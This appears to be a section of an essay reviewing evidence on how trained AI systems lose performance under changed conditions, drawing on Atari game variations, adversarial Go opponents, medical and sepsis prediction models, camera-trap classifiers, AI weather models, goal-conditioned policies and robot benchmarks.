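The abstract of the HackAtari paper says that agents "systematically exhibit huge performance drops" on simpler versions of their tasks. IMPALA lost more than half of its raw score in 15 of the 32 variations, nearly as many as PPO. Its average over the altered games still stayed above the level of human experts, but that average combines very different results. In the 15 games that people also played, IMPALA beat the published expert score in five, sometimes by a factor of more than ten, and scored zero in four. The expert scores also come from the original games, and an expert would presumably do better when the game is easier.

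IMPALA was still the most robust of the six agents. It was one of the few to do well when the cars stopped, and the only one to keep most of its lead in Pong when the opponent stopped moving. PPO used the same style of network and failed at both, which suggests that IMPALA's robustness came from its training method, or perhaps from luck in training. The researchers also had to run IMPALA on different software from the other agents, so small differences in the test conditions could have contributed.

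Some agents receive a description of the objects on the screen instead of the raw picture, either as a set of masks showing where the objects are or as a list of their positions and types. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues report an average loss of only about 20% for these object-centred agents. The reason is clearest in games where only the colours change, because black-and-white masks leave out colour. When the player's boxer turned red, PPO with raw pixels fell from 99 points to −1, but PPO with masks stayed at 96. When River Raid changed colour, the pixel agent fell from 16,186 to 368 and the mask agent only from 7,958 to 7,850.

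Object descriptions helped much less when the game behaved differently. None of the six object-centred agents scored a point in Seaquest without enemies or in Kangaroo without dangers, and the masked agent's score fell from 290 points to 4 in Frostbite with rearranged floes. In Freeway with stationary cars, some of these agents did as well as before or better, while others never crossed the road. An average of 20% therefore poorly predicts the effect of any particular change. Some of the object-centred agents had also trained on only 40 million frames and started from lower scores, so their scores had less room to fall.

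### The comparison with people

Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues recruited volunteers online and included 128 of the 160 who completed the study in the final analysis. They assigned each participant one of 15 games. Participants practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played a scored round of it for another 15 minutes, and then played the altered version for 15 minutes. The researchers paid a bonus for high scores in both scored rounds.

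People's average score was higher in the altered version of 13 games and lower in two. In Bank Heist, where police cars replace two of the banks, it fell from 269 to 242. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player is put in a particular maze, it fell from 997 to 674, a loss of 37% of their lead over random play. These two changes are not simplifications by the researchers' own criterion, because people's scores fell. But each game had only eight or nine volunteers, and the confidence intervals before and after the change overlap widely in both games. Leaving both games out would not help the agents much, since all five that played Bank Heist scored zero in the altered version.

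The design favours people in two ways. The volunteers all played the original game first, so they had practised for about half an hour before it changed, and some of their improvement probably comes from that practice. A second group that played the original twice would have shown how much. The volunteers could also keep learning during the 15 minutes of the altered game, but the agents' parameters were frozen. The agents' scores therefore measure only zero-shot performance, while the human scores also include recovery. Scores from the volunteers' first few lives in the altered game would have allowed a closer comparison.

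Beginners also have little skill to lose. The volunteers lost at Pong by about 15 points in the original version and 12 in the altered one, and in Boxing they did slightly worse than random play in both. IMPALA scored 76 in Breakout with a red paddle and ball, which was a quarter of its usual score but still seven times the human average.

A more basic objection is that people bring a lifetime of experience to the test, while the agents have experience only of their one game. The volunteers knew that a parked car won't run over a chicken. An agent that has never encountered a stationary car hasn't learned this, even after more practice at Freeway than any person has ever had. This may well be the main reason people did better. The objection doesn't affect the first premise, which is about how much the agents lose, whatever the cause, but it matters for the third, because people's advantage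 may come from prior learning rather than a separate talent for adapting.

The object-centred agents provide a rough test of whether missing experience explains these failures, because they start with one thing that people bring to a game, the division of the screen into objects. If the explanation is right, these agents should avoid failures that depend on recognising objects but still have the others. This is roughly what happened. New colours barely affected them, but their performance often collapsed when the game's dynamics changed. Procgen also supports the explanation, since agents did better on new levels after more varied practice, with no change in how they learned.

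The comparison shows that most changes in the study were easy for a person with half an hour of practice, so the agents' losses are hard to attribute to the difficulty of the changes. This gives some support to the third premise if "general systems" means people. The study did not include an AI system with broad training, so it does not show whether one would cope as well.

### Follow-up work

The largest follow-up, JAXtari, does not come from an independent group. Delfosse and colleagues rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch to run on graphics processors. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games, then tested them on altered versions without further training. Performance fell under most of the modifications, including simplifications and purely visual changes. HackAtari alters games by overwriting the console's memory. The new programs do not depend on this, so that method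 probably did not cause the original drops in performance. The agents also found the same shortcuts in the rebuilt versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist as in the originals.

The rebuilt games differ slightly from the originals in timing and collisions. Delfosse and colleagues say that these differences prevent agents trained in one version from moving directly to the other, though a person would probably notice little. They therefore compared how agents learn in each version.

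Both studies used only three random seeds, which is few given how differently equally good copies of a model can behave after a change. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used five, training each kind of agent on 13 Atari games before testing it on HackAtari variations. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested ten Breakout agents per training method, with new colours, after every million training steps. Repeated tests like these can show whether an agent becomes more or less robust as it trains.

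### Unusual opponents in Go

The Atari agents failed in altered games, but programs for the board game Go can fail even when the rules and board are the same as in training, because the opponent is also part of the context. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mainly by playing against itself. Unlike the Atari agents, it also searches through possible continuations before each move.

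Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it plays Go so badly that human amateurs can beat it. Its main strategy is to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small group and then to surround the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. KataGo trained by playing copies of itself, and such positions would rarely arise in those games, so it had little training in evaluating them.

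The same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training, but Wang and colleagues found that KataGo remained vulnerable. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested more thorough defences, including repeated rounds of training against new attackers and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the attacks known at the time, but newly trained attackers still beat every defended program, mostly with other versions of the same encircling trick.

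These results concern the worst opponent a determined search could find, while Goertzel's claim is about what typically happens. KataGo will almost certainly beat a strong human player who has never heard of the trick, even though that player is also a new opponent. Comparing KataGo with the amateurs who beat the attacking program isn't quite fair either, because nobody trained that program to exploit amateurs.

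## Medical, ecological and weather models in unfamiliar conditions

The differences between hospitals are more representative of ordinary changes than those in the Atari experiments, which the designers chose. When a model that reads scans moves to a new hospital, the scanners, patients and working habits all differ a little. External validation tests a model on patients from other institutions, while internal validation uses patients from the original institutions whose data was held back from training.

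Most of these tests report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. The AUC does not depend on how common the disease is or on where a hospital sets the threshold for an alarm.

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covers 83 studies of neural networks that diagnose disease from medical images. The studies tested all 86 of their models on images from a new institution. The table shows how the models' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed in that test.

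| Change in score | Share of the 86 models |
|---|---|
| No loss | 19% |
| Loss of less than 0.05 | 33% |
| Loss of 0.05 to 0.10 | 24% |
| Loss of 0.10 or more | 24% |

Scores fell for about four in five models, but half of all the models lost less than 0.05 or nothing. A loss of 0.10 is serious, because a model that falls from 0.95 to 0.85 ranks the healthy patient above the ill one in 15% of pairs instead of 5%. So if a move to another hospital counts as a small change, the first premise held clearly for about a quarter of these models.

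These figures could overestimate or underestimate the drop caused by the move itself. Choosing the version of a model that does best on the developers' own patients inflates the internal score, so some of the drop would have appeared even with new patients from the same hospital. On the other hand, the review could only count models that somebody had tested elsewhere, and the untested ones may well be worse. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found an external test in only 18.8% of studies, and suggests that groups with strong methods may be more willing to run one.

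### Newer reviews of medical imaging

Newer reviews also find that most models lose some accuracy, but the size of the loss depends heavily on which models they include. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, searched for studies from 2022 to mid-2025 that reported both internal and external results. They screened 318 titles and abstracts, rejected 211 for lack of external validation, and eventually included six studies. The median AUC loss was about 0.03. The review also gives sensitivity (ill patients caught) and specificity (healthy patients cleared) for four of the six. Each table cell shows the internal result, then the external one.

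| Scan | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT (COVID-19) | 0.91 → 0.90 | 88% → 83% | 87% → 91% |
| Prostate MRI (cancer) | 0.95 → 0.91 | 96% → 95% | 68% → 67% |
| Nasopharynx MRI | 0.92 → 0.88 | 80% → 74% | 91% → 93% |
| Neck CT (fractures) | – | 85% → 86% | 94% → 70% |

At the new site, the chest model missed more ill patients but correctly cleared more healthy ones, while its AUC barely changed. Raising the threshold would have much the same effect. The model still separated ill patients from healthy ones about as well as before, but its scores had drifted downwards, so a lower threshold would probably have restored the earlier balance between missed cases and false alarms.

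Changing the decision threshold could not have restored the fracture model's earlier performance. The model caught as many fractures as before, but it raised false alarms in 30% of patients without a fracture, up from 6%. The new patients were older, and Suleman and colleagues suggest that age-related changes in the spine or poorer scans caused the errors. The test included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from the high fifties to the low eighties, still well below the earlier 94%.

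Broader training data seemed to help. A model for detecting multiple sclerosis in brain scans scored 0.836 at a new site after ordinary training and 0.933 after its developers added artificial lesions to the training images. Models trained on data from several centres also tended to lose less performance in unfamiliar conditions. This pattern comes from only six studies and needs checking, and the centres could have differed in other ways.

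Results in reviews of single diseases vary much more. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose slightly at an Indian hospital, from 96.4% to 98.2%, and a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from other groups of speakers. Another model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients and on healthy people) fell from about 82% to between 38% and 65% on a language missing from its training. In *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma*, a review of an eye cancer, three models did about as well or better elsewhere. One model's score rose from 0.864 to 0.931, possibly because tumours in the new group developed differently, making the cases easier. An external score can therefore rise or fall because of how hard the new patients are to diagnose, regardless of the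 model's robustness.

*A Systematic Review of Cross-Population Shifts in Medical Imaging Analysis*, a preprint covering 50 studies from 2015 to 2025, gives the highest estimate, a loss of 10 to 25% on unseen populations. But it reviewed studies of methods for dealing with population shifts, and researchers who want to show that a method works have reason to choose a setting where the loss is large.

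It is unclear whether newer models perform better on data from new settings. *Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* reports that internal AUCs rose slightly between 2019 and 2026 while external AUCs fell. This trend could be a coincidence, because the internal and external results came from partly different models and the review rates its own pooled estimates as very uncertain. The same trend would also appear if developers were getting better at fitting their own data.

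### The Epic sepsis model

The best-documented case is a model that warns hospital staff about sepsis. Its maker, Epic Systems, supplies patient-record software to more than half of US hospitals. The first version, from 2018, was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from a patient's record and turns the total into a risk score. It updated each patient's score every 15 minutes.

Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured 0.63 over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. With the alarm threshold at 6 points, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed the other 1,709. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to check about eight patients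 for each case they found. All but 183 of the patients it caught were already getting antibiotics on time.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures may come from a change in the task specification rather than the move to a new hospital. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, traces the gap to different definitions of which patients have sepsis and when it starts. Epic had counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated its onset from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of US health agencies and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Since the hospital and the definition changed together, the study can't show how much each contributed.

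The way onset was dated also made a shortcut possible. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which predict a sepsis diagnosis very well because doctors place them when they already suspect an infection. A warning is of little use by then. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes a later study that tested the model on data from before patients had received any tests or treatment. The model did no better than a coin toss. The antibiotic cue still worked, unlike the opponent's paddle in Pong, which stopped working as a cue when conditions changed, but the hospital needed a warning before any antibiotics were ordered.

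Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Doctors would presumably also find sepsis harder to spot among patients who are all very ill. Without doctors' results on the same patients, one can't tell how much of the drop is due to flaws in the model.

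### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses many decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 visits at four US health systems. (Andrew Wong also led the 2021 study.) For each health system, the researchers chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

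| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of alerts that were right | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version, running silently on the same patients, had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7 to 14% of its alerts were correct. The new version was better at every site and every threshold. Its AUCs roughly matched the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had measured in its own tests, so the large gap between Epic's figures and outside ones had disappeared.

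The threshold still differed a lot between sites. Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught well under 60% of cases in Michigan. The model is also unreliable in the first hour for patients whose blood count has not come back. The researchers followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis within that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases in Michigan and 10% at Emory. Emory's staff may get blood results sooner, and a small difference in routine like this can determine whether a patient gets a usable score.

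All four systems had fine-tuned the model before they switched it on, so their results do not show how it performs at a new hospital without tuning. In a preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested it without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. The AUC was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned versions. This suggests the untuned model was already fairly robust, although a version tuned at the same hospitals might have done better.

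However, the same preprint casts doubt on what such an AUC means. The usual method reduces each stay to one score. For patients who developed sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest of the whole stay. Choosing the score this way requires knowing in advance whether and when sepsis will occur, and it leaves out false alarms that septic patients set off days earlier. When the researchers instead went through each stay hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC for the same model and patients fell to 0.62. The share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. The other validations also found lower figures for single predictions than for whole stays, though the differences were smaller. At the four health systems, the AUC for sepsis within 12 hours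 was between 0.75 and 0.85.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) come close to isolating the effect of a changed task specification. They trained the second version of the model on about 250,000 visits to Mass General Brigham hospitals, using the Sepsis-3 definition. They then ran it silently for nearly six months and evaluated the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. The table gives the AUC and the average precision, which is roughly the share of alerts that are correct, averaged over all possible thresholds.

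| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | research; the model's training | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| SEP-1 | hospital quality reports | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | public-health statistics | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Switching to SEP-1 raised the AUC and lowered the precision. The cases that meet SEP-1 seem easier for the model to recognise, but there are fewer than half as many of them, so a larger share of the alerts are false, as happens when a diagnostic test is used in a clinic where the disease is rarer. Switching to the Adult Sepsis Event definition lowered both measures. None of the three results shows a collapse in performance, because the definitions overlap so much that a model trained on one is still useful for the others, unlike the Atari agent in River Raid, which kept firing when the game forbade it.

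The case supports the second premise fairly well. The first version did not improve by itself in any hospital, and fixing it required a new model from Epic and local training. The new version also reached hospitals slowly. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using it, and more than 100 still used the old one.

### Wildlife cameras

Ecologists have a similar problem with models that identify animals in photographs from camera traps, fixed cameras that take a picture when something moves. *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (O'Shea-Wheller and Murray, 2026) describes a network trained on more than 3 million of these photographs from 18 studies across the United States. It was about 97% accurate on photographs from those studies, but its accuracy fell to as little as 36% on other collections from the same region.

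A camera trap photographs the same trees and rocks thousands of times. If engineers choose test photographs at random, most will have backgrounds that also appear in the training data, and this familiarity may account for much of a high score. A new site changes the background, the camera's distance and angle from the animals, and the mix of species. Eighteen studies are a broad base for a narrow system, but they still did not cover enough of this variety.

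O'Shea-Wheller and Murray conclude from cases like this that most current measures of how well a model transfers are severely misleading outside tightly controlled conditions. They argue that a benchmark score (a score on a standard test) carries over to real use only if the test data vary in the same way as the data in use, and that this is practically never true in an open setting such as a forest, because there is always some new combination of light, angle, background and species.

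Their article is a perspective piece that cites failures others had reported and presents no new experiments. The 36% was the worst result among several collections, so it does not show what a typical ecologist should expect. The claim that benchmark scores may be "entirely decoupled" from real error rates is also too strong as a general rule. Miller and colleagues found that across many shifts, a model's ordinary accuracy predicted its accuracy after the shift almost exactly. But this relationship predicts well only after someone has measured other models on the new data. An ecologist who knows the 97% score but has no labelled photographs from her own forest cannot tell whether to expect 90% or 36%.

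She would be less exposed to the model's mistakes if it could flag the photographs it was likely to get wrong. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray cite a comparison on six collections of medical images in which methods that did better on unfamiliar data were no better at detecting the model's mistakes on familiar data. MYCIN also gave no warning of its mistake when it treated cholera with tetracycline.

They propose that researchers publish their test images and state the conditions under which a score should hold, as car makers do with an operational design domain. They also propose that journals require a preview tool, a web page where readers can run the model on their own labelled pictures before relying on it. Wong and colleagues likewise advise each hospital to test the sepsis model on its own patients. These measures only reveal the loss of performance, and someone still has to repair the model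 or decide not to use it.

### Record-breaking weather

The hospital and camera-trap studies had no rival system with a different design to show whether the loss was avoidable, but weather forecasting has one. For decades, forecasters have relied on numerical models, which divide the atmosphere into small boxes and use the laws of motion, heat and moisture to calculate how each box changes over time. A leading example is HRES, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The newer AI models contain no such equations. Pangu-Weather, for instance, learned from a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2017 to predict the atmosphere 1, 3, 6 or 24 hours ahead, and it chains these steps together for longer forecasts. The best AI models now have better average scores than HRES, but because they learned from past weather, they might do worse when the weather has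 no precedent.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained two versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model. One was trained on all the weather from 1979 to 2015, and the other on the same data without tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above, on a scale that runs from 1 to 5. The two versions were about equally accurate for the world's weather in general. But the version trained without strong cyclones could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast Category 5 storms from later years. This experiment shows the harm from missing data more cleanly than any hospital study, because the researchers removed only one kind of event.

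They also trained versions on data that left out strong cyclones in only one ocean region, such as the North Atlantic. These versions kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, so the model could apply what it had learned from other oceans. Sun and colleagues call this "translocation" in a follow-up on Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024. An event with no precedent in one region can still resemble events elsewhere in the model's training data.

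*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, *Science Advances*, 2026) compares the physics-based model HRES with three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi. A record here is a temperature or wind speed more extreme than any in the data for the same location and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. At nearly all forecast ranges, HRES made smaller errors than the AI models on record heat, cold and wind. The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for record heat and too warm for record cold. Their errors grew larger the further the weather went beyond the old record.

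Part of this comes from how engineers train such models rather than from unfamiliar weather. They usually train them to minimise the squared error, and the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the record is 40 degrees and tomorrow will be either 36 or 42, with equal probability. A model trained this way will forecast 39, so it will never forecast a new record in this situation. A numerical model calculates one possible course of events, so it will forecast 42 about half the time.

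But averaging can't be the whole explanation. If the temperature does reach 42, the averaging model is 3 degrees out, a squared error of 9. The numerical model is right half the time and 6 degrees out the other half, an average squared error of 18. So with equally good information, a model that averages should have the smaller squared error even on record days. If the AI models did worse than HRES by squared error, they must also have been wrong about which outcomes were likely, as one would expect if they cannot extrapolate.

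HRES is as narrow as its AI rivals, since it only forecasts the weather. It seems to have coped better with record-breaking conditions because it is built on equations that air obeys at 42 degrees just as it does at 30. Its makers still have to approximate processes smaller than a grid box, such as cloud formation, using assumptions that could fail in extreme weather. Even so, this evidence suggests that a system's robustness depends more on the kind of knowledge it contains than on how many tasks it can do. HRES's advantage applies only to changes of context. It would be no better than Pangu-Weather at a new task, such as estimating how many people a heatwave will send to hospital.

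### Newer weather models and fairer comparisons

Other researchers have questioned how well the advantage of physics-based models holds up, partly because a test on record days alone rewards a model that exaggerates. A model that forecast 3 degrees too high every day would look very good on the days when records fell but bad on all the others, so a fair test also has to count false alarms.

*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) tries to explain why earlier studies of extremes reached opposite conclusions. It compares HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and a newer AI model, Aurora, on forecasts of up to ten days from 708 starting times in 2022, a year that none of the AI models had trained on. It uses Zhang and colleagues' definition of a record. All four models start from the same ECMWF estimates of the state of the atmosphere, and their forecasts are scored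 against the same set of estimates. Otherwise a model could score worse merely because its starting data differed slightly from the data used to score it.

One of its measures, the potential CRPS, applies the same statistical correction to every model's forecasts before scoring them. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) adapts this measure to give extremes more weight. The correction matters because a model that reliably forecasts 38 degrees when the truth is 41 still provides useful information, since a forecaster who knows about the error can add 3 degrees. As with the chest model, the system may retain more useful information than is apparent from its raw output. But someone outside the system has to make the correction, and for unprecedented weather there may be no past cases to base it on.

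More recent, probabilistic AI models also avoid the problem with averages. They produce a set of possible forecasts, so a few can show the record even if most don't. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (2026) reports that these models forecast record-breaking heat better than numerical models do, whereas Zhang and colleagues had found the reverse for the earlier generation of AI models.

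AI models can also do poorly on cyclones that are unusual in ways other than strength. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather was better overall than numerical models at predicting the paths of cyclones from 2020 to 2024, but worse on rare storms that abruptly changed direction, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

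The newer result on record heat is evidence against the idea that learned models fail wherever their data run out. Many local records are probably ordinary weather somewhere else, so a model may be able to use what it learned from hotter places, as FourCastNet did with other oceans. If so, the newer models may do well on most records and still fail on heat that no place on Earth has had before. Whatever the explanation, the improvement came from better narrow models, since the probabilistic models, like HRES, forecast only the weather.

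## Systems that take the task specification as an input

When River Raid restricted firing, the Atari agents played on as before, partly because nothing in their input described the rules. Their policies had the form $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in a situation $s$ and leaves no place to enter a new goal. Designers can add one. A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, also receives a description $g$ of the task, such as a target position, a set of rules or a sentence. During training, the designers vary $g$ and look for the policy with the highest average

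$$\mathbb{E}_{g \sim p(g)}\big[J_g(\pi)\big],$$

where $J_g(\pi)$ is the total reward the policy can expect on task $g$, and $p(g)$ is the range and frequency of tasks in training. After that, the parameters can stay frozen, and a user changes the task by changing $g$. This works for the tasks that $p(g)$ covered well, provided that the policy has learned to use $g$ at all.

### Variable rules in Go and chess

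In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Black moves first, so White receives extra points, called komi, typically 7.5. AlphaGo Zero, a program DeepMind presented in 2017, taught itself to play better than any human, but only on one board size and with one komi.

Even a one-point change in komi can reverse the result. Suppose Black finishes 7 points ahead on the board. White wins by half a point if the komi is 7.5, but Black wins by half a point if it is 6.5. A program trained only with a komi of 7.5, and only to win rather than to maximize its margin, would steer towards this result as White even when the komi was 6.5. It could not detect the mistake from the stones, because they are the same in both cases.

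KataGo, the Go program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019), takes the rules as part of its input. Besides the stones and recent moves, its network receives the komi (White's compensation for moving second), the version of the ko rule (which forbids repeating earlier positions) and whether players may kill their own stones. One layer of the input marks which points are on the board, so the same network can play on boards of different sizes. The network also calculates averages over the whole board and scales them by the board's width, which helps the same parameters work at every size.

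In training, KataGo played itself under randomly chosen rules:

- Half of the games (37.5% in the first two days) used the standard board of 19 by 19 lines. The others used boards from 9 by 9 to 18 by 18, with larger boards more common.
- The komi was usually between 4 and 10, but 5% of the time it came from a much wider range.
- There were two versions of the ko rule, and killing one's own stones was allowed in half of the games.

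The main training run took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors. Wu thought the randomisation very likely had only a limited effect on the program's final strength. He wanted it mainly to make KataGo more useful to amateurs who analyse their own games. However, his matches between KataGo and other top programs all used the standard board and a komi of 7.5, so they don't show how much strength it keeps at unusual settings. Varying the rules also didn't stop KataGo from losing to the strange opponents of Wang and colleagues.

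DeepMind took the other approach with chess, training a new copy of AlphaZero from scratch for each variant of the game. AlphaZero, like its predecessor AlphaGo Zero, learns by playing itself. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) explores what chess would be like under nine altered rules. In one variant, nobody may castle. In others, pawns can move sideways, players can capture their own pieces, or stalemate counts as a win instead of a draw.

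This required little human work per variant. The researchers had to program the new rule. For two variants, they also had to adjust the rule that ends a game after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, because pawns that can move backwards or sideways could otherwise prolong a game forever. They used the same training settings for every variant, including a million training steps, and supplied no human games or advice on strategy. They had no rival programs to measure the new versions against, so they relied partly on the judgement of former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the paper.

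The researchers never tried the ordinary chess version under the new rules, so the study doesn't show how badly it would have played. AlphaZero looks ahead before it moves, and it might have kept much of its skill if it had looked ahead under the correct new rules. The study is therefore not evidence for the first premise, but it does bear on the second, because it separates two kinds of work that "reconfiguration" could mean. People specified the new rules and started the training, but the program worked out the new strategy by itself.

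A KataGo user who wants a different komi has to specify it, but KataGo doesn't need to be retrained. It would be odd to call this reprogramming, since a human player also has to be told the new komi.

### Successor features

KataGo trained under each kind of rule it would face. But an agent can sometimes handle a goal it hasn't trained on, if the goal is a new combination of things it already tracks. Barreto and colleagues introduced one way to do this in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016).

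Let $\phi_t$ be a list of numbers, called features, that describe what happens at step $t$. For an office robot, $\phi_t$ might be $(1, 0)$ when it delivers a coffee, $(0, 1)$ when it delivers a parcel, and $(0, 0)$ otherwise. A task is a list of weights $w$, which give the value of each feature, and the reward at each step is $\phi_t \cdot w$, the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. The value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following policy $\pi$ is the expected total of future rewards:

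$$Q^{\pi}_{w}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, \phi_t \cdot w\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, \phi_t\right] \cdot w = \psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w.$$

As before, $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The weights can move outside the expectation because they are the same at every step. The remaining expectation, $\psi^{\pi}$, gives the policy's successor features, which are the amounts of each feature the policy is expected to collect. These don't depend on $w$, so once the robot has learned them for a policy, it can calculate how good that policy is for any weights with one multiplication per feature.

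Suppose the robot has learned a coffee policy with $\psi_1 = (0.9, 0.1)$ and a parcel policy with $\psi_2 = (0.2, 0.8)$.

| Task | Weights $w$ | Coffee policy | Parcel policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee only | (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Parcels only | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Both count equally | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

When people in the office want parcels instead of coffee, the robot switches to the parcel policy without any training. If it still receives rewards, it may not need a person to tell it the new weights, because it can estimate $w$ by comparing those rewards with the features it observed.

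When both errands count, the two policies tie at 1.0, although a policy trained for both might score much higher, for example by carrying the coffee and the parcel on one trip. The robot can do somewhat better than the table suggests by using generalised policy improvement, which means comparing its stored policies at every step and picking the action with the highest value under any of them. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, the coffee policy has little remaining value, so the robot switches to parcels. But it won't find the combined trip if picking up both items first has a low value under both policies. The choice of policies to store therefore matters, and *Constructing a Good Behavior Basis for Transfer using Generalized Policy Updates* (2021) is about how to build a good set. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) expresses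 the result as a single policy that takes the situation and the weights as inputs, which is a goal-conditioned policy in the sense above.

If the office now wants the robot not to spill the coffee, no choice of weights will express this, because neither feature records spills. As in McCarthy's point about Samuel's checkers program, the robot can't learn a preference it can't represent. It may still do acceptable work. A follow-up by Barreto and colleagues, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), shows that some performance guarantees hold even for rewards that the features can't express exactly. If the penalty for a spill is a twentieth of the reward for a coffee, the old coffee policy will be nearly as good as before, but if a spill ruins a carpet, following that policy could be worse than staying still.

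Successor features also help only when the goal changes. The numbers in $\psi$ predict what a policy will achieve in the world where the robot learned it. If the lift breaks, the predictions are wrong for every task, and the robot has to learn them again.

### Robots that take written instructions

A sentence is a much more flexible way to specify a task than a list of weights. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) take camera images and a written instruction and output movements of a robot arm. Engineers usually start with a model trained on images and text from the web, train it further on recordings of many robots, and then fine-tune it on demonstrations of the tasks it will perform.

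The most common test for these models is LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated household tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove. The tasks come in four groups: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Many models succeed in more than 90% of attempts. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, apart from barely visible differences in where the objects start.

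In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts for four of them.

| Change | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera position | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Arm's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
| Reworded instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
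| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Background | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Extra or moved objects | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

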